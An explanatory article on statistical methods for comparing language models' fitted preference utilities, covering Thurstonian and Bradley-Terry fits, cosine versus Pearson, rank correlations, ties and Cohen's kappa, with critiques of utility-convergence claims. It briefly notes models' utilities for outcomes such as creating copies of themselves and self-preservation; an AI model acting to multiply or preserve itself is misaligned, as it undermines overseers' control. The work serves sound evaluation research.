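# Measuring How Similar Language Models' Preferences Are

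## Background: from a model's choices to a list of utilities

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually pick an answer when asked which of two things it would rather have happen. Researchers ask a model thousands of these questions and summarize its answers as a list of numbers, one for each thing the questions described. A higher number means the model picks that thing more readily. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities. To measure how similar two models' preferences are, researchers ask both models about the same things and measure how similar the two lists are.

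Much of the current work follows a procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Utility Engineering* and applied to 23 models. They also reported that more capable models have more similar utilities, a pattern they named utility convergence. "Preference" here describes behavior. As Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, it means that a model's choices look as if they came from an ordering of the options, and it implies nothing about the mechanism that produces them.

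### Outcomes and questions

Researchers start with an outcome set, a list of things for the model to compare, such as states of the world, people, countries or values. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some are catastrophic ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation"), and some concern AI itself ("A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan"). The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a public website, ranks prominent people, companies and countries. Chawla and colleagues used jokes and, separately, the people in the path of a runaway car.

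In the limitations section of their conference version, Mazeika and colleagues point out that each outcome is news relative to some present state of affairs, which the prompt does not specify. For example, a model that already assumes cancer is curable may assign little utility to news of a cure. They conclude that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable", though they found little distortion in practice.

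Researchers then ask the model forced-choice questions about pairs of outcomes. Each prompt shows one outcome as option A and another as option B, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with a single letter. Because many models favor one letter or one position, researchers ask every question twice, swapping the outcomes the second time, and pool the answers. A model that replies "A" both times therefore counts as evenly split between the two outcomes.

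They also repeat the question. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same prompt can produce different answers. Mazeika and colleagues took ten answers in each order. If the model chose the fall in poverty over the kayak in 17 of the 20, its choice probability for that pair is 17/20, or 0.85. Twenty answers measure this probability only in steps of five percentage points, but the team found that taking more barely changed the utilities.

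Studies differ a lot at this stage, which matters when comparing their results. The Center for AI Safety asks for a brief reason before the choice, takes one answer for each order of the two options, and drops refusals, so a pair on its dashboard can only be a win, a loss or a tie. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word before it produces one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two permitted answers and rescales them to sum to one, so it doesn't need repeated answers. Chawla and colleagues deliberately vary the prompts, using four wordings of each question and randomly assigned labels instead of a fixed "A" and "B".

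Researchers also choose the direction of the scale. In the runaway-car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues asked which person should be sacrificed and recorded that person as the winner, so a high score means the model would let that person die. Anyone comparing those scores with a list built from "whom would you save?" has to flip the sign of one set first.

### Fitting one number per outcome

Choice probabilities describe pairs of outcomes and may be inconsistent with one another, since a model can favor x over y, y over z, and z over x. To get one utility per outcome, researchers assume a simple rule for how choice probabilities depend on utilities, then find the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

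In the usual story, each outcome has a utility that wobbles from one asking to the next, and the model picks whichever outcome happens to be higher at that moment. Statisticians call this a random utility model. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the wobble follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Outcome x then has a mean utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which says how far the utility typically strays from the mean. If x and y wobble independently, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ(x)² + σ(y)². The model picks x whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

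P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the fall in poverty has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the kayak has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The predicted probability that the model chooses the fall in poverty is therefore Φ(0.8/1), or about 79%.

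The main alternative carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each outcome a single strength θ and no separate spread:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y)))

This is the logistic curve, which looks much like Φ but has a different scale and slightly heavier tails. With the same difference of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry probability is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%. To reach the 79% of the first example, the two strengths would have to differ by 1.31. The same set of answers can therefore produce a gap of 0.8 in one study and 1.31 in another, only because the curves differ. Both models are also used outside AI. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), an acoustics paper, describes both as ways to turn listeners' comparisons into scores for qualities such as loudness.

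In either case, the software adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The result is the utility vector, a list of one model's fitted utilities in a fixed order, one per outcome. A Thurstonian fit also yields the spreads, but comparisons between models generally use only the means.

Researchers can test how well the vector describes the model by leaving some pairs out of the fit and checking whether the utilities predict the model's answers to them. Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted 92.0% of held-out choices for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and 50.3% for an artificial chooser that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies an 85% threshold on this test before going further, and all 28 of its fits passed. Passing does not prove that a single list of utilities fully describes a model's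 preferences. Chawla and colleagues found systematic inconsistencies that no single ordering can produce, even with noise, so some vectors may be averages over several orderings.

### The zero point and the unit

Both formulas contain only differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves those differences, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. The answers therefore can't determine where zero lies, so the software has to choose a zero point. Chawla and colleagues push the scores to sum to zero. *UtilityBench* (2026), which uses a Bradley-Terry fit to estimate how bad different mistakes would be, subtracts the median instead. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard sets its zero strength at 1500, following Elo chess ratings.

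A positive utility therefore means only that the outcome ranks above the software's reference point, not that the model regards it as good. Even a list made up entirely of disasters would have positive entries once centered. Finding a real zero takes a different kind of evidence. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on whether language models have anything like pleasant and unpleasant states, describes one attempt. Ren and colleagues could treat utilities as positive or negative only after they added a technique for locating an absolute zero.

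The unit is arbitrary as well. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the Thurstonian example makes the difference 1.6 and the square root 2, so the ratio is still 0.8. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets the unit by fixing every standard deviation at 1. The Bradley-Terry formula sets it in a similar way, with a fixed amount of built-in noise. The dashboard then multiplies each strength by 400 and divides by the natural logarithm of 10, so a gap of 0.8 becomes about 139 Elo points. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of choices under uncertainty, sets both the zero and the unit by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

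When a fit fixes the noise in this way, it measures utilities in units of that noise. A model that picks the fall in poverty 79% of the time gets a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.31, and one that picks it 98% of the time gets a gap of 3.89. The second model may care more about poverty, or it may just answer more consistently, and the choices alone can't show which. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about temperature, which acts as the scale of the noise in a model's answers. As temperature approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so its choices show which option has the higher utility but not how much higher it is.

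In that case only a ranking remains, which carries less information than a fitted utility because any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If three outcomes have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0, 1 and 2, the middle one beats the bottom one 73% of the time, and the top one beats the middle one equally often. Squaring the strengths gives 0, 1 and 4, which keeps the order, but the top outcome should now beat the middle one 95% of the time. We can distinguish these two lists from choice probabilities but not from the order alone, which is why Mazeika and colleagues, in their background on decision theory, describe utility functions as unique only up to monotonic (order-preserving) transformations. Their fitted Thurstonian means are more constrained, because only the zero and unit are arbitrary and the relative spacing carries information, provided the assumed bell curve is roughly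 right.

### Which pairs the model answers

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. At 20 answers per pair, that is about 2.5 million answers per model, so most large studies ask about a fraction of the pairs and use the fitted utilities to predict the rest. An algorithm usually chooses which pairs to ask about. The general idea is called active learning, which Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues describe in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* as building queries step by step so that each is likely to be as informative as possible about the chooser's preferences.

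Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears twice, and fit a first set of utilities. The algorithm then looks for unanswered pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted means and have appeared in few questions so far. It draws a batch of up to 500, asks the model about them, refits the utilities, and repeats. Close pairs are more informative than lopsided ones, because if the model prefers a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike 20 times out of 20, the true probability of that choice could be 95% or 99.99%. The team stopped at 8,965 pairs per model, about 7% of all possible pairs, and found the resulting utilities more accurate than those from the same number of random pairs. They tested the fit on randomly drawn pairs.

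Which outcomes are "close together" depends on the model, so two models that start from the same outcome set soon receive different questions. If the two selections were independent, two sets of 8,965 pairs would have only about 640 in common. The real overlap should be larger when the models have similar utilities, because the same pairs will then be close together for both, but this makes the overlap itself depend on the similarity under study. Comparing the two utility vectors is still legitimate because both cover all 500 outcomes, though it relies on the fitted curve to connect outcomes that neither model compared directly. Counting how often two models gave the same answer is harder to defend, since the shared questions are few and unrepresentative.

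Asking every model about every pair avoids this problem but requires a shorter list of outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which measures how a model's preferences shift between deployment settings, cut a set of 510 outcomes down to 50 because covering every pair of the full set in its five settings would have taken about 13 million answers per model. Fifty outcomes make only 1,225 pairs. The shorter list covers less, but the study kept the six domains that mattered most to the original safety conclusions, including human life, money and self-preservation.

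### What a claim of convergence asserts

Most research on whether preferences converge compares different models with one another, although the word "converge" suggests movement over time. The word covers three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

Sometimes it means only that models are similar. Measuring this requires only two utility vectors and a similarity measure, but the resulting number is hard to interpret on its own. If the outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty, almost any two sensible choosers will look similar.

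A more demanding claim is that models are more similar than some baseline. Supporting it requires computing the baseline on the same questions, and the claim is stronger when the baseline is harder to beat. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which studied one-word answers rather than utilities, shows how much the result can depend on the choice of baseline. It asked 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories and tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared unusual answers. The test found 259 pairs that shared more of these answers than a simple random baseline predicted. But two models that both tend to avoid the most common answer will coincide on rarer ones even if they are not otherwise similar. Under stricter baselines that allow for patterns of this kind, the count fell to zero, although a single pair shares so few rare answers that the test could easily have missed a real link.

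Another claim, made by Mazeika and colleagues, is that models' preferences become more similar as capability rises. Testing this requires many models, the same set of outcomes for all of them, and a separate measure of capability (they used scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam). A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 on some measure of similarity would support the claim, even though the most capable models would still have little in common. The claim would be false if similarity were 0.9 at every level of capability. Noise makes the test difficult, because weak models answer less consistently and random error makes two vectors look different even when the underlying preferences are the same. Measured similarity could therefore rise with capability simply because more capable models answer more consistently.

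## Theory: what cosine similarity and correlation measure in fitted utilities

Researchers compare two models by reducing their utility vectors to a single number. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare models, and Pearson correlation to check whether one model's utilities stay consistent when the language or wording of the questions changes. The formulas differ only in that correlation first subtracts each vector's mean, which matters a great deal here because fitted utilities have an arbitrary zero point.

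### The two formulas

Write uᵢ for the first model's utility for outcome i, and vᵢ for the second model's. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ² )

The numerator multiplies the two utilities for each outcome and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, drawn as arrows starting at zero.

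Pearson correlation first subtracts each model's own average, written ū and v̄:

r(u, v) = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / ( √Σ(uᵢ − ū)² × √Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² )

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. When both means are already zero, the two measures are equal.

Multiplying all of one model's utilities by a positive number, which changes their unit, affects neither measure because the number cancels between the numerator and denominator. A negative multiplier flips the sign of both. Adding a constant to all of one model's utilities, which moves their zero point, leaves Pearson correlation unchanged because the mean rises by the same constant, but it generally changes cosine similarity.

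This makes Pearson correlation convenient for comparing measurements on different scales. *Machine individuality* (2026) correlated models' ratings of words with published human ratings on 14 attributes, and did not have to rescale the human pleasantness scores, which ran from 0 to 1.

A less obvious choice is how to average several correlations. The same study used the Fisher transformation, converting each r to arctanh(r), averaging those values, and converting the result back. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, so high correlations pull the average up. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various US politicians and found a correlation of 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. The plain average is 0.56, and the Fisher average is 0.84. A study that reports average similarity over many pairs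 of models should specify which average it used.

### A six-outcome example

Suppose two models have the following utilities for six outcomes.

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| An asteroid strikes | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Policy A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Policy B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Policy C | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.09 |
| Policy D | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
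| Sum | 0 | 0 | 7.32 |

Each vector's squares add up to 8.68, so the product of the two lengths is also 8.68. The cosine is 7.32/8.68 = 0.84, and because both vectors average zero, the Pearson correlation is 0.84 too. The models have opposite utilities for every policy, even though most people would call 0.84 high. A rank correlation from the same table is much lower.

### Moving the zero point

Adding 3 to every utility in the table doesn't change the differences between outcomes, so both models' choices and the Pearson correlation stay the same. The cosine, however, rises to 61.32/62.68 = 0.98.

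The increase comes from the shared constant. When two vectors have the same average m and the same standard deviation s, their cosine is

cos = (m² + r s²) / (m² + s²)

When m = 0, the cosine equals r. As m grows, the m² terms dominate and the cosine approaches 1 whatever r is. In the shifted example, m is 3 and s is about 1.2, so even two unrelated vectors (r = 0) would score 0.86 rather than the zero a reader might expect.

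Researchers use different zero points. The table below applies several to the six outcomes, treating the utilities as Bradley-Terry strengths for the Elo row. "Unrelated" means a pair of vectors with the same average and spread but a Pearson correlation of zero.

| Zero point | Cosine of the two models | Cosine of an unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| At the average outcome | 0.84 | 0 |
| At the worst outcome | 0.96 | 0.73 |
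| 3 units below the average | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Elo scale with the average at 1500 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

A shift can also lower the cosine, even though it doesn't change what the models prefer. Adding 3 to all of model 1's utilities lowers the cosine from 0.84 to 0.31, and also subtracting 3 from all of model 2's lowers it to −0.74.

This could produce a false trend. For example, a quirk in the fitting software might leave weak models with vectors that average zero and strong models with vectors that average one standard deviation above zero. The cosine would then be about 0 among the weak models and 0.5 among the strong ones, even if all the models had unrelated preferences. Centering every vector first removes the problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* centers its utilities to mean zero, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025), a statistics paper, shifts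 the scores in its simulations to sum to zero.

Centering discards information when the zero has a meaning, as in the work by Ren and colleagues that *Do bots feel bad?* reviews. With an absolute zero like theirs, two models that both rate nearly everything on the list as good have something in common, which cosine similarity would pick up and Pearson correlation would not. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives zero a meaning, though not an absolute one, by including "no change" as an outcome and fixing its utility at zero in every setting, so a positive utility means that the model prefers the outcome to the status quo. The drawback is that an error in measuring "no change" shifts every other utility. If the fit places "no change" 0.2 too low relative to the other outcomes, their utilities all come out 0.2 too high.

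### Extreme outcomes carry most of the weight

The score is so high because poverty and the asteroid contribute 4 each to the sum of the products in the six-outcome table, while the four policies together contribute −0.68. If the models had agreed on every policy, the cosine would have been 1, so complete reversal on four of the six outcomes lowers it by only 0.16.

The same thing happens with utilities fitted to a real model's answers. *extracting utility functions from llms*, a blog post that re-implements the method of Mazeika and colleagues, estimates utilities for 19 outcomes from the choices of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The outcome "Lose $1,000,000" has the most extreme utility, −1.79, and accounts for 26% of the vector's squared length. Seven outcomes with utilities between −0.2 and 0.25 together account for less than 1%. These seven include getting a free lunch and having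 many additional copies of itself created, and AI safety researchers would probably be more interested in the second. If another model matched Llama on the other 12 outcomes but had the opposite sign on all seven, the cosine similarity between the two models' utilities could still be 0.98.

On a long list, a small minority of outcomes can dominate the cosine in this way. If 50 of 500 outcomes have utilities of 2.5 or −2.5 and the rest have utilities of 0.5 or −0.5, the 50 extreme outcomes supply 74% of the squared length. Two models that agree on those 50 and are unrelated on the other 450 would have a cosine of 0.74. These magnitudes are plausible, since Mazeika and colleagues put the scale of their real utilities at roughly −3 to 3.

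One reasonable defense of this weighting is that a disagreement about whether an asteroid should hit the Earth matters more than a disagreement about kayaks. Cosine and Pearson both detect disagreements like the one about the asteroid. If model 2 in the example had a utility of +2 for the asteroid strike, the cosine would fall from 0.84 to −0.08. An outcome that is extreme for one model and neutral for the other also lowers the score, because it lengthens one vector without adding to the numerator.

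The defense works less well when almost any chooser would rank the extreme outcomes the same way. The score then mostly reflects agreement we could have predicted without running the experiment.

### Intensity and uncertainty drop out

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation ignore the overall scale of the utilities, so neither can distinguish a model with strong preferences from one that is close to indifferent. If we divide all of model 1's utilities by 10 and compare the result with the original, both measures equal exactly 1. But with every standard deviation in the Thurstonian formula fixed at 1, the original model picks the fall in poverty over policy A about 86% of the time, and the scaled-down model only about 54%.

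Measuring this difference requires a separate statistic. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports "decisiveness", the average distance of the predicted choice probability from 0.5 over all 124,750 pairs of its 500 items. It ranges from 0 for a model that is indifferent between every pair to 0.5 for one that is always certain. Model 1 scores about 0.32 and its shrunken copy about 0.04.

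Mazeika and colleagues measure something similar, which they call average confidence. It is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over pairs. GPT-4o reached 90.3%, and their artificial random chooser reached 58.7%. The random figure exceeds 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly, and the more common side averages about 59% of the flips. Two models could therefore have a cosine near 1 even if one is as confident as GPT-4o and the other is only slightly more consistent than a coin.

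The fitted variances don't affect the cosine either, although they make up half of the 1,000 parameters that Mazeika and colleagues estimate for each model. Suppose two models both have model 1's means, and every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2 except policy A in the second model, which has a standard deviation of 2. Their cosine is 1, even though the first model picks policy A over policy B more than 99.9% of the time and the second does so only 69% of the time.

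### The element-wise standard deviation

Mazeika and colleagues also used a second measure of convergence. For each model, they took its utility vector and those of the four models closest to it in MMLU accuracy. They computed the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome, then averaged over outcomes. A small average means that the five models have nearly the same utilities. In the conference version, this average has a correlation of −97.6% with MMLU accuracy, so the utilities get closer together as models become more capable.

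Unlike cosine and Pearson correlation, the average standard deviation across outcomes depends on the unit of utility. For two models, the standard deviation at each outcome is half the gap between their utilities (dividing by the number of models), and the average in the six-outcome example is 0.27. If we halve all of both models' utilities, the average falls to 0.13. By this measure the models are now twice as close, although their cosine is still 0.84 and they still have opposite utilities for every policy.

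Differences in spread can also make similar models look different. A copy of model 1 with every utility halved has the same ordering and relative spacing as the original, so their cosine is 1, but their element-wise standard deviation is 0.23. That is nearly as large as the 0.27 between models 1 and 2, which are opposed on two-thirds of the list. Differences in the zero point can have the same effect. Adding 3 to every utility in one of two identical vectors produces a standard deviation of 1.5.

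The choice between the normal and logistic curves affects this measure too. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* caps the probability that the strongest option beats the weakest at 98% in its simulations, so utilities can span at most 2.05 units on the normal curve and 3.89 on the logistic. Switching from the normal curve to the logistic would therefore nearly double the element-wise standard deviation.

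Researchers therefore have to put the vectors on a common scale before using this measure. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets the noise in its Thurstone model to 1. This works within one model, but across models, the more decisive ones end up with more widely spread utilities. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists normalizations that fix the maximum and minimum, the maximum and mean, or the overall spread. Fixing the maximum and minimum makes the scale depend on only two outcomes, so an error in either one rescales every utility.

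When every vector has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the measure adds no evidence beyond what the cosine matrix already shows. For a group of five models, the variance at each outcome, averaged over outcomes, then equals 0.8 × (1 − r̄), where r̄ is the average Pearson correlation between pairs in the group. (The 0.8 becomes 1 if the software divides by four instead of five.) The vertical axis of the published plot runs from 0.1 to 0.7. On standardized utilities, 0.7 would mean an average correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.1 would mean about 0.99.

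The −97.6% should also be interpreted with some care. Models next to each other in MMLU accuracy share most of their neighbors, so the points on the plot are averages over overlapping groups. This overlap smooths the curve and tends to make the trend look tighter than it would with separate groups.

### Did the original study center its utilities?

Neither version of *Utility Engineering* states whether Mazeika and colleagues centered or rescaled the utilities before taking the cosine. A definite answer would have to come from the public repository of code and data that the paper links to.

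Circumstantial evidence suggests that the team centered its utilities. It calls its cosine values "correlations" and describes the Pearson matrices in its robustness checks as similar to the cosine matrix, as we would expect if the two measures were equal. Its utilities run from about −3 to 3, so zero is near the middle. A figure in the conference version shows five sample outcomes with utilities from −0.76 to 0.92. Three are negative although none is a disaster, which we would expect if zero marks the average outcome. The re-implementation in *extracting utility functions from llms* standardizes the means to average 0 and standard deviation 1, then adjusts the variances so that every predicted choice stays the same. But this is a blogger's code, so it cannot establish what the original team did.

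If the team centered the vectors, the published cosines are Pearson correlations and don't depend on the choice of zero point. Rescaling the vectors as well would not change the cosines, but it would make the element-wise standard deviation give the same information as the correlations. If the team did not rescale, some of the fall in that standard deviation could come from a change in the spread of the utilities. The direction of that effect is hard to guess. More capable models answer more decisively, which would spread their utilities further apart if the noise were fixed, and so work against the reported trend. But the team's fit estimates the noise separately for each outcome, so greater decisiveness can show up as smaller variances instead of more widely spread means.

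If the vectors were not centered, the cosines depend on where each utility scale's arbitrary zero falls as well as on how similar the preferences are. The effect may still be small, because each comparison raises one outcome's utility and lowers the other's by the same amount. Simple gradient descent (adjusting the utilities step by step to improve the fit) therefore leaves their average where it started, usually close to zero. Many programs use variants that adjust the step size for each utility separately, which can let the average drift. Anyone with the fitted utilities could check by computing the Pearson correlations and comparing them with the published cosines.

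Models may also assume different present states of the world. Centering would not correct for this, because those assumptions change particular utilities, while centering subtracts the same average from all of them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest giving every model the same starting assumptions, and say this would help convergence analyses most.

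## Theory: rank correlation and agreement on choices

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation depend on how far apart a model's utilities are. Rank correlations use only the order of the outcomes, and choice agreement uses only which option each model picks from each pair. Moving the zero point, changing the unit or stretching the scale therefore doesn't affect these measures, as long as the order stays the same. Their values can also be very different from the cosine. In the six-outcome example, where the models agree about poverty and the asteroid but reverse all four policies, the cosine is 0.84, while the rank correlations are 0.43 (Spearman) and 0.20 (Kendall).

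### Three measures on the same six outcomes

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the two models' ranks.

| Outcome | Rank, model 1 | Rank, model 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Policy C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Policy D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Policy B | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| An asteroid strikes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 20 |

When no outcomes share a rank, there is a shortcut that uses only the number of outcomes n and the rank differences d:

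ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43

Kendall's tau compares outcomes two at a time. A pair is concordant if both models put the same outcome higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N pairs in total,

τ = (C − D) / N

Six outcomes form 15 pairs. Both models rank poverty first and the asteroid last, so the nine pairs that include either outcome are concordant. The other six pairs compare one policy with another, and all are discordant. Tau is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20.

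Choice agreement is the share of two-option questions, posed identically to both models, on which they pick the same option. If each model picks the outcome it ranks higher, the models agree on exactly the concordant pairs, so their choice agreement is 9/15, or 60%.

Without ties, tau and choice agreement carry the same information. Call the agreement a. Then C = aN and D = (1 − a)N, so

τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

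Two unrelated orderings agree on about half of all pairs, which gives a tau of about 0. Tau makes it easier to see that 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

The measures differ on this example because they give poverty and the asteroid different weights. For the cosine, these two outcomes supply 92% of each utility vector's squared length. Rho uses evenly spaced ranks, so the two outcomes supply 71% of the squared length of each centered rank vector. Tau weights all pairs equally, and 60% of them include poverty or the asteroid. Rank measures reduce the influence of these easy outcomes but don't remove it. Without them, rho and tau would be −1 and choice agreement would be zero.

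Rho and tau also treat large moves differently. Moving one outcome ten places down a long list creates ten discordant pairs, and so does swapping ten separate pairs of neighbors. Tau falls by the same amount either way. But rho falls much further for the long move, because the squared rank differences add up to 110, compared with 20 for the ten swaps.

Tau is usually closer to zero than rho, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. If two models' utilities follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.84 corresponds to a rho of 0.83, a tau of 0.63 and choice agreement of 82%. The two models in the example have the same Pearson correlation but agree on only 60% of pairs. A shortfall this large suggests that a few extreme outcomes produce most of the correlation.

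Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example from machine translation, where researchers compare automatic quality scores with human ones. Adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores produced a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82. They recommend reporting both coefficients when the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order.

The drawback of rank measures is that they ignore how large a disagreement is. The models rank policies C and D in opposite orders, with utilities 0.6 apart in each model, and this counts as one disagreement among 15 pairs. It would count the same if the utilities were only 0.001 apart, even though the models would then be almost indifferent between C and D and a small measurement error could have produced the reversal.

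### Ties

Fitted utilities almost never tie, but raw answers often do, as when a model replies "A" in both orders and so picks each option once. Some studies also accept a refusal as a third answer.

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The simplest version of Kendall's measure, tau-a, still counts tied pairs in the denominator, so even two identical lists score below 1 if they contain ties. The version called tau-b adjusts for this:

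τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂) )

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only for model 1, and T₂ is the number tied only for model 2. The formula leaves out pairs tied for both models, so shared indifference between two options does not raise the correlation.

Deutsch and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose a model is indifferent between four outcomes and ranks two others above them, with utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Another model has the same indifference but reverses the top two, so it matches on 14 of 15 pairs. A third model ranks the six outcomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, inventing an order among the four tied ones, and matches on only nine. Their tau-b scores are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a measure that counts shared ties as agreement, which gives 0.93 and 0.60. (The formula τ = 2a − 1 also survives ties, for tau-a, if every tied pair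 counts as half an agreement.)

Whether a tie shared by two models should count as agreement depends on what the tie means. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes between items that really share a rank and items whose order can't be determined from the data. A model that splits its answers 10–10 over 20 askings may well be indifferent. If a model is asked only once with the options in each order and answers "A" both times, it has picked each option once, but we may have learned more about its position bias than its preferences. I would not count two such ties as evidence of similarity.

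Breaking ties arbitrarily is worse, because the same rule can put tied items in the same order for both models. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties between search results by document ID inflated similarity in this way. Sorting tied outcomes alphabetically would do the same.

### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Rho and tau treat a disagreement near the top of a ranking like one near the bottom. Rank-biased overlap, a measure popular in research on search engines, gives more weight to the top. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common, A_d, and then averages over depths with weights that shrink as d grows:

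RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + ...)

The persistence p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. In the six-outcome example, the overlap is 1 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two, 1/3 at depth three, 3/4 at depth four, and 1 at depths five and six. If we assume it stays at 1 beyond depth six, RBO is 0.78 with p = 0.5 and 0.88 with p = 0.9.

An RBO score means something different from a correlation, because it runs from 0 to 1 and has no fixed value for unrelated lists. With p = 0.9, even a six-item list and its exact reverse score 0.68, because 59% of the weight falls on depths six and beyond, where both lists contain the same items. With p = 0.5, the same two lists score 0.09.

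RBO is better suited to long lists and also works when lists are cut off or share only some of their items. A researcher might use it to compare each model's 20 most preferred outcomes. If the worst outcomes matter more, reversing both lists puts the most weight on them.

### Cohen's kappa and lopsided answers

Choice agreement doesn't account for how often two models would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts an estimate of this:

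κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the two models answered independently, each with its own overall answer rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when P_o equals P_e.

When one answer is much more common than the other, P_e is high, and kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always agree. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates this with two raters who each answer yes or no about 100 cases.

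| Both yes | They differ | Both no | Agreement | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The result in the last row, which statisticians call a paradox, arises because each rater says yes 95% of the time. They would therefore agree on about 90% of cases even if neither looked at them. In the scenarios of *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes evident once one category covers more than 60% of cases. It also occurs with language models. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) compared how a Gemini model and GPT-4o-mini labeled lyrics. For the theme of seeking belonging, kappa was only 0.337, although raw agreement was relatively high.

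Another problem with using kappa on forced choices is that the result depends on how we label the answers. Suppose 100 questions each offer a choice between saving a life and receiving a sum of money. Both models choose the life 95 times, and they never choose the money on the same question. If we label the answers "life" and "money", this is the last row of the table, and kappa is −0.05. If we label the same answers "A" and "B", and the life is option A in half the questions, expected agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.80.

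Both numbers are correct, but they adjust for different sources of agreement. Labeling by letter removes the agreement that comes from a shared habit of picking "A". When neither model has that habit, P_e is 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1, the same as tau without ties. Labeling by content removes the agreement that comes from both models preferring lives to money, which may be the preference the researcher wants to study.

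### High rank correlation with low kappa

*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) shows how much rank correlation and kappa can differ in practice. Eighteen models graded 6,081 student answers from a programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). Spearman correlations between models ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89. Kappa ranged from about 0.20 to 0.74 and was consistently lower than the corresponding correlation.

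This is partly because some models grade more strictly than others. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave 1,281 zeros and 2,593 full marks, while GPT-4.1 nano gave 4,186 zeros and 1,631 full marks. Given how often each model used each grade, they could have matched on at most 52% of answers, which caps their kappa at 0.34 no matter how similarly they ranked the students. Kappa also counts 0 against 0.5 as the same level of disagreement as 0 against 1.

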